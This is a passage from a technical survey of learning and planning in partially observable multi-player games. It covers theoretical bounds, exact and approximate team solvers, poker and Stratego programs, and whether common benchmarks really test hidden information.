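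The theory is thinner partly because conditions that make a single-player problem tractable are often not enough for several players. Observability, for example, is not enough when the players share no information. Each condition from the single-player theory therefore needs an additional assumption, such as information sharing or independent transitions, and a new proof.

### Results that do not add up

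The theorems for Markov games rest on a common model with no special conditions, so researchers can compare them directly. In 2021, three groups independently analysed V-learning-style algorithms. Two obtained bounds that scale as H⁶ and one obtained H⁵, all of which could be compared with the lower bound of H³ episodes. Later extensions to aggregative and robust games started from the same model.

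The theorems for POMGs have no such common scale. Liu and colleagues measure difficulty by α, Liu and Zhang by γ and the pattern of sharing, and Jordan and Kamgarpour by ρ and how well the players explore. Arora adds a limit on how sharply the opponent can react. We learn little about the other bounds from improving one of them, and observability and filter stability even work against each other. The lack of a common scale seems to best explain why the theory feels scattered. It is partly a consequence of hardness, since no tractability result is possible without some condition.

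Infeasible computation is a weaker explanation for the shortage of sample bounds. The polynomial bound for weakly revealing games does depend on an infeasible step, finding an equilibrium of a table that lists every deterministic joint policy. But sample bounds for Markov games can also leave the equilibrium to an unspecified planner. The first method in the table of transition counts does this, and its guarantee covers Nash equilibria that nobody knows how to compute efficiently. Ignoring computing time makes sample bounds easier to prove, so it cannot be the reason that POMGs have few of them. It does explain why so few of the POMG bounds have led to programs that anyone can run. For coarse correlated equilibria of a Markov game, the planner only has to solve a linear program for each state, but for a POMG, planning is usually as hard as the original problem.

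### Different questions and different goals

Control theorists and reinforcement learning researchers have long studied hidden information with different aims. Control theorists usually assumed a known model and asked what form an optimal policy takes. Learning theorists asked how many episodes a learner needs, and mostly began with fully observed states. In 2021, Jin and colleagues noted that in most practical work on decentralised learning, players also see only part of the state, but their paper did not address this difficulty.

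In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Eduardo Garrido-Merchán complains that game theory and reinforcement learning still use separate vocabularies for identical structures. He also warns that a reduction valid for planning may be useless for learning, and calls this the most common source of confusion in the area. His example is the occupancy state, because updating it requires the transition and observation probabilities, which a learner doesn't have.

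The separation delayed some results. Nayyar and colleagues published the coordinator method for teams in 2012, and Liu and Zhang's learning algorithm, which builds on the same split between common and private information, appeared in 2023. But that is only one case, and a different vocabulary makes a theorem harder to find without making it false or unprovable. If the separation were the main obstacle, progress should be fast now that researchers read both literatures. The results since 2022 fit that prediction, but they are too few to test it well.

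Researchers also disagree about what an algorithm should achieve. Liu and colleagues, like Liu and Zhang, look mainly for equilibria. Jordan and Kamgarpour look for a Nash equilibrium that players can reach without communicating, and Arora aims for low policy regret. A theorem about one goal seldom yields a theorem about another.

Theorists who study fully observed Markov games disagree just as much about whether to focus on stationary policies, history-dependent policies, optimal equilibria or regret, but they have produced a large body of work. Disagreement about goals therefore leaves fewer POMG results on each one, but it doesn't explain why there are so few in total.

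### How far the gap has narrowed

Even the theory of fully observed Markov games, in which every player sees the state, is recent, and researchers in the field have often called it incomplete. In 2022, Daskalakis and colleagues wrote that beyond two opponents "our understanding is lagging". A year later, Foster and colleagues said that decentralised algorithms with guarantees were scarce.

POMGs were not far behind in sample complexity, since Liu and colleagues published their polynomial bound in 2022, the year after V-learning. The larger remaining difference is how the bounds grow with the number of players. V-learning's bound depends on the largest action set, while the bounds for weakly revealing games and for shared information depend on the product of all the players' actions and observations. Separate estimates like those in V-learning would remove only part of that product. If ten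 players share what they see and each has two possible observations, the common information has 1,024 possible new values at every step, even before counting actions. Jordan and Kamgarpour avoid the product only for players who affect each other through rewards alone.

The gap in computing time has narrowed from exponential to quasi-polynomial for the classes that Liu and Zhang study. Observability alone is not enough to close it completely, because standard complexity assumptions rule out a polynomial-time planning algorithm even for one player.

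No algorithm can be both sample-efficient and computationally efficient for weakly revealing games in general, unless every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time randomised algorithm. Any POMDP becomes weakly revealing if we add a player who sees the state but has no influence on play, so a learner needs only polynomially many episodes. If the learner also ran in polynomial time, a planner with the POMDP's tables could simulate those episodes and find a near-optimal policy in polynomial time, which is PSPACE-hard. In fully observed Markov games, V-learning is efficient in both senses.

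## What solvers and trained agents achieve in practice

Programs play poker and Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, as well as strong human players, and teams of trained agents win battles in video games. All of these games are POMGs, but how much these successes count against the intractability theorems depends on what each program computes. A solver for a small game may prove that its policy is optimal, while the only evidence for a large-game program's policy is often its record of wins.

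### Exact solvers for teams

In 2007, horizon 4 was close to the limit for exact planning in the two-player tiger problem. The method in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) solved it in 72 seconds, while the only earlier algorithm that could solve it took a few hours. The strongest exact algorithm now is a search that Wietze Koops and colleagues published in 2023. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray still call it the state of the art in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026), and it solved horizon 10 of the tiger problem in 271 seconds on their desktop computer. In the original tests, it solved horizon 12, where the number of joint policies has 3,908 digits, in 762 seconds.

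The search builds a joint policy one decision at a time, where a decision is one player's action after one history. For each unfinished policy, it computes an optimistic estimate of the reward by assuming that the players can pool some of their early observations. It always extends the unfinished policy with the highest estimate. When a finished policy has the highest estimate, that policy is optimal, because the estimates are never too low. Older versions chose all the actions for a step together, which meant 43 million options at step four of the tiger problem. The newer version replaces that choice with 16 decisions of three options each.

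It also merges histories that leave a player with the same belief about the state and about its partner's history. While both players listen for the tiger, only the number of growls from each side matters, so the 512 possible sequences of nine growls reduce to ten cases.

In the tiger problem, the team optimum is 5.19 at horizon three, 10.38 at six, 15.57 at nine and 20.76 at twelve. At these horizons, the players can achieve the optimum by repeating the three-step policy and carrying no memory from one repetition to the next.

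The horizon alone is a poor guide to difficulty. In a problem about two robots that collect cans and recharge their batteries, the number of merged cases stays constant however long the game lasts, and the same search solved 1,500 steps in under two minutes. On a small grid where two robots try to meet, the search ran out of time or memory at seven steps.

### Near-optimal policies for longer games

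Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, reach horizon 100 by not requiring a provably optimal policy. Their planner considers only policies that depend on a player's last few observations, at most three in their tests, and discards unpromising partial policies. A separate algorithm computes an upper bound on the team's optimal value by solving an easier game in which the players learn the state every few steps. The optimal value lies between the value of the best known policy and this bound.

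| Problem | Horizon | Best known policy | Upper bound | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots pushing boxes | 100 | 2,433.5 | 2,453.4 | 0.8% |
| Two Mars rovers | 100 | 249.9 | 265.7 | 6% |
| Two robots meeting on a grid | 50 | 40.5 | 47.2 | 14% |
| Tiger | 100 | 170.9 | 206.4 | 17% |

The best policies for the rovers and the grid come from older methods. In the tiger problem, repeating the three-step policy 33 times and then listening once more earns 169.3. Years of work on long horizons have improved on this simple plan by only 1.6. Nobody knows whether a much better policy exists or the upper bound is loose.

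Other planners improve one player's policy at a time, which is fast but can stop at a poor equilibrium. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) illustrates this with a one-step game. Two players each choose a or b, and the team receives 2 if both choose a, 6 if both choose b and −10 if they differ. If each starts by choosing a with probability 0.9, the first player expects 0.8 from a and −8.4 from b, so it settles on a. Its partner then does the same, and the team is stuck at 2.

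Sinha and colleagues make the players favour risk at first by replacing the expected reward E[X] with

(1/λ) log E[e^(λX)],

which gives extra weight to high rewards. With λ = 1, action a scores about 1.9 and b about 3.7, so the first player switches to b and its partner follows. The algorithm then lowers λ towards zero, so that it ends by maximizing the ordinary expected reward. It also mixes each new policy with the old one, because a player who drops an action completely stops visiting the situations to which that action leads.

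With a fixed amount of memory per player, this procedure reaches a joint policy that no player can improve alone, in time polynomial in the size of the game. In tests, it came close to the best known results on several standard problems, and more memory gave higher rewards. The theorem guarantees only this kind of local optimum, so it does not contradict the NP-hardness of finding the best policy with limited memory.

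The planner in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* sometimes accepts a change that lowers the reward, to avoid getting stuck in poor local optima. Because it chooses one player's rule at a time, it can pick the action for each history separately. Each such choice takes time polynomial in the size of the occupancy state, though that size still grows exponentially with the horizon.

### Small games between two opponents

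In a game between two opponents, a solver's quality can be measured by the exploitability of its policy, the most that an opponent could gain by knowing the policy and playing a best reply to it. An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero.

Many solvers of such games are based on counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a form of self-play. After each round, the program computes, for every situation a player could face, how much more each action would have earned there than the player's current policy. It adds up these regrets over the rounds and plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. If the totals for folding, calling and raising are −2, 1 and 3, the player calls a quarter of the time and raises otherwise. In a two-player zero-sum game, if each player's average regret is at most ε, their average policies form a 2ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. The variant CFR+ resets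 negative totals to zero, so the program quickly resumes playing an action that starts to look good.

Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs*, compare CFR+ with methods based on occupancy states. Their method keeps one policy per player and computes its payoff against the opponent's best response. It then uses a linear program to find a better decision rule for each step and mixes that rule into the old policy. The point-based method from *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* estimates values at a sample of occupancy states, and the sample grows exponentially with the horizon.

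| Game | Horizon | Value to player 1 | Exploitability, new method | Exploitability, point-based | Exploitability, CFR+ | Time for CFR+ relative to the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger with opponents | 10 | −1.97 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 4.7 |
| Matching pennies | 50 | 10 | 0 | out of time | 0.03 | 3.3 |
| Shared radio channel | 100 | 1.06 | 0.03 | out of time | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Recycling robots | 100 | 4.9 | 0.68 | out of time | 2 | 3.1 |

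Some of these games are adapted from team problems by giving the second player the negative of the first player's reward. The running times for CFR+ include the time spent measuring exploitability, which the new method obtains as a by-product. The exploitability values are approximate. A fourth solver, from 2023, handled the tiger game only up to horizon three before it ran out of time. Even the best result for ten steps of that game has an error of about 9% of the game's value, so a POMG with very few states can still be hard to solve when the players are opponents.

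### Poker

Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which the size of each bet is fixed, is far larger than these test games, with about 3 × 10¹⁴ situations in which a player must act. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta used CFR+ to compute a strategy for it with almost no exploitability. A perfect opponent who knew the strategy could win, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. The computation took roughly 900 years of processor time, spread over thousands of processors.

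Several features of poker make this possible:

- **Known rules.** The program can compute the consequences of every action without having to discover them by playing.
- **Two opponents.** An equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game whatever the other player does.
- **Public actions.** Both players see every bet, so the only private information is each player's two cards, which can take 1,326 values.

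Public actions also let a planner plan in the middle of a hand, because they bring the occupancy state close to an ordinary belief. The planner can summarize the past by the bets on the table and a probability for each set of cards each player might hold, without histories of unseen actions.

In no-limit poker, where players choose the size of their bets, the full game is too large even for CFR+. The strongest programs compute a rough strategy in advance and solve the current situation in more detail as they play. They have beaten professionals, but winning is weaker evidence than low exploitability. In 2016, Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling tested earlier no-limit programs against a simple opponent built to exploit them, and the programs lost more per hand than a player who always folds. The program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, even though an equilibrium strategy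 guarantees very little with more than two players.

### Stratego and Generals.io

In Stratego, each of two players secretly arranges 40 pieces and must find and capture the other's flag. One player's pieces can be arranged in about 1.4 × 10³³ ways, compared with 1,326 possible two-card hands in Texas hold'em, so a planner can't list every arrangement with its probability. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates that the whole game has 10⁵³⁵ states.

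*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a neural network that learned the game by self-play and chooses its moves without search. Ordinary self-play can cycle, as when a rock-paper-scissors player switches from rock to paper to scissors and back. DeepNash's training adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which makes the policy converge. The current policy then becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In small two-player zero-sum games with exact calculations, this leads to a Nash equilibrium.

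DeepNash aims for an equilibrium, but with a neural network and a game as large as Stratego, it isn't guaranteed to reach one. The evidence for its strength is that it won nearly every match against other programs and reached third place among the expert human players on the Gravon platform. In 2025, Samuel Sokota and colleagues presented a much stronger Stratego program that searches during play.

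Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) needed even less game theory in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Generals.io is a strategy game in which each player sees only the part of the map near their own territory. The researchers trained a neural network by plain self-play for seven days on four graphics processors, with rewards based only on winning or losing. Their simulator produces more than 40 million frames per second on a single processor, which is only possible because the rules are known. The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month run on the public ladder and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

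The humans still won 85 of those 306 games. A match score is an average against particular opponents, and it does not limit how well an opponent trained specifically to beat the agent could do. People face the same hidden information as the program, so an agent can beat all of them and still be far from an equilibrium.

### Training together, acting apart

The most common approach for teams in deep reinforcement learning is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, one program has access to every player's observations and often the hidden state, but each player's final policy uses only that player's own history. Liu and Zhang describe this as a form of information sharing that practitioners have long used and theorists have seldom analysed.

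Training this way makes learning much easier, as seeing the hidden state does in the combination lock, but planning remains hard. The proof that team planning is NEXP-complete already assumes a central planner that has complete tables and must find decentralised policies. In the tiling game, seeing both players' squares does not reveal a valid tiling.

A common design trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate how good each joint action is. If the critic sees only the state, its estimates can mislead the players. In the tiger problem, it has to give listening the same average value whether a player has heard two matching growls or two conflicting ones, although listening again is far more useful after conflicting growls. A critic that also sees the players' histories avoids this problem, but it has much more to learn.

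Another widely used method, QMIX, gives each player a score for each of its own actions and combines the scores into an estimate of the team's reward. The estimate never falls when a player's score rises, so the players can find the best joint action under the estimate by each choosing their own highest-scoring action. This rule also limits which rewards the estimate can represent. In the game with rewards of 2, 6 and −10, a player's better action depends on its partner's choice, so no such combination of scores can reproduce the table. QMIX therefore has no general guarantee of finding a team optimum, even with unlimited data.

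### Whether the benchmarks test hidden information

Researchers long tested these methods on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each learner controls one unit with a limited view. In 2022, Benjamin Ellis and colleagues showed that policies that observed only the current time step could win a sizeable share of games in many of these battles, because every game of a given battle began in much the same way and a team could memorize a sequence of moves. They then released SMACv2, which randomizes the units and their starting positions, and a further variant that restricts what the players see.

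High scores on the original benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a method copes with hidden information. In the tiger problem, by contrast, players need their observations to score well. At horizon ten, players who ignore what they hear can do no better than listen at every step, for a total of −20, while the team optimum is about 15.2.

A stricter test is how much the players would gain by pooling what they know, because observations can be essential in a game even if it hardly matters that they are private. Al-Husseini and colleagues computed the optimal reward for several planning problems, both with private histories and with fully shared histories.

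| Problem | Horizon | Private histories | Everything shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 10 | 15.2 | 60.5 |
| Medical evacuation by air and sea | 7 | 3.27 | 6.62 |
| Mars rovers | 6 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| Box pushing | 4 | 98.6 | 99.6 |
| Firefighting | 5 | −7.07 | −6.98 |

In box pushing and firefighting, letting the players share all their information raises the reward by only about 1%. Good results on these problems, including the near-perfect one for box pushing at horizon 100, show that a planner can plan under uncertainty, but they are little evidence that it can coordinate players who know different things. In the tiger problem, where private information matters most, the gap between the best known policy and the upper bound is still 17%.

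Al-Husseini and colleagues also studied versions in which players can communicate only some of the time. In the evacuation problem, these players earned 6.36, or 96% of the reward with full sharing. In the tiger problem at horizon ten, this limited communication raised the optimum to 34.7 and cut the computing time from 271 seconds to less than one.

### Why the hard games remain hard

The theorems describe how computing time must grow, in the worst case, over an infinite family of games, and they give no bound for any single game. Limit hold'em is one fixed game, and 900 processor-years happened to be enough for it. A version with a larger deck and more rounds of betting would need more.

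The solvers also depend on regularities that the hard games lack. They merge histories that lead to the same belief or keep only the last few observations, and both methods work well when old information soon stops mattering. In the tiling game on a board with side 1,024, the state has fewer than 3,000 possible values and the game lasts 41 steps. But each player can receive any of about a million squares, and each square has its own set of neighbours, so no two squares lead to the same belief about the state and the partner's square. Merging therefore saves nothing, and a player who remembers only the last three observations forgets most of the digits that identify its square.

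A typical POMG is harder to describe. Researchers chose the planning benchmarks partly because solvers could finish them, and people designed poker and Stratego for human play. Neither group is a random sample of the games that arise in robotics or communication networks. Allen and Zilberstein called average-case difficulty an open problem in 2009, but it has no agreed definition because it depends on which games one counts.
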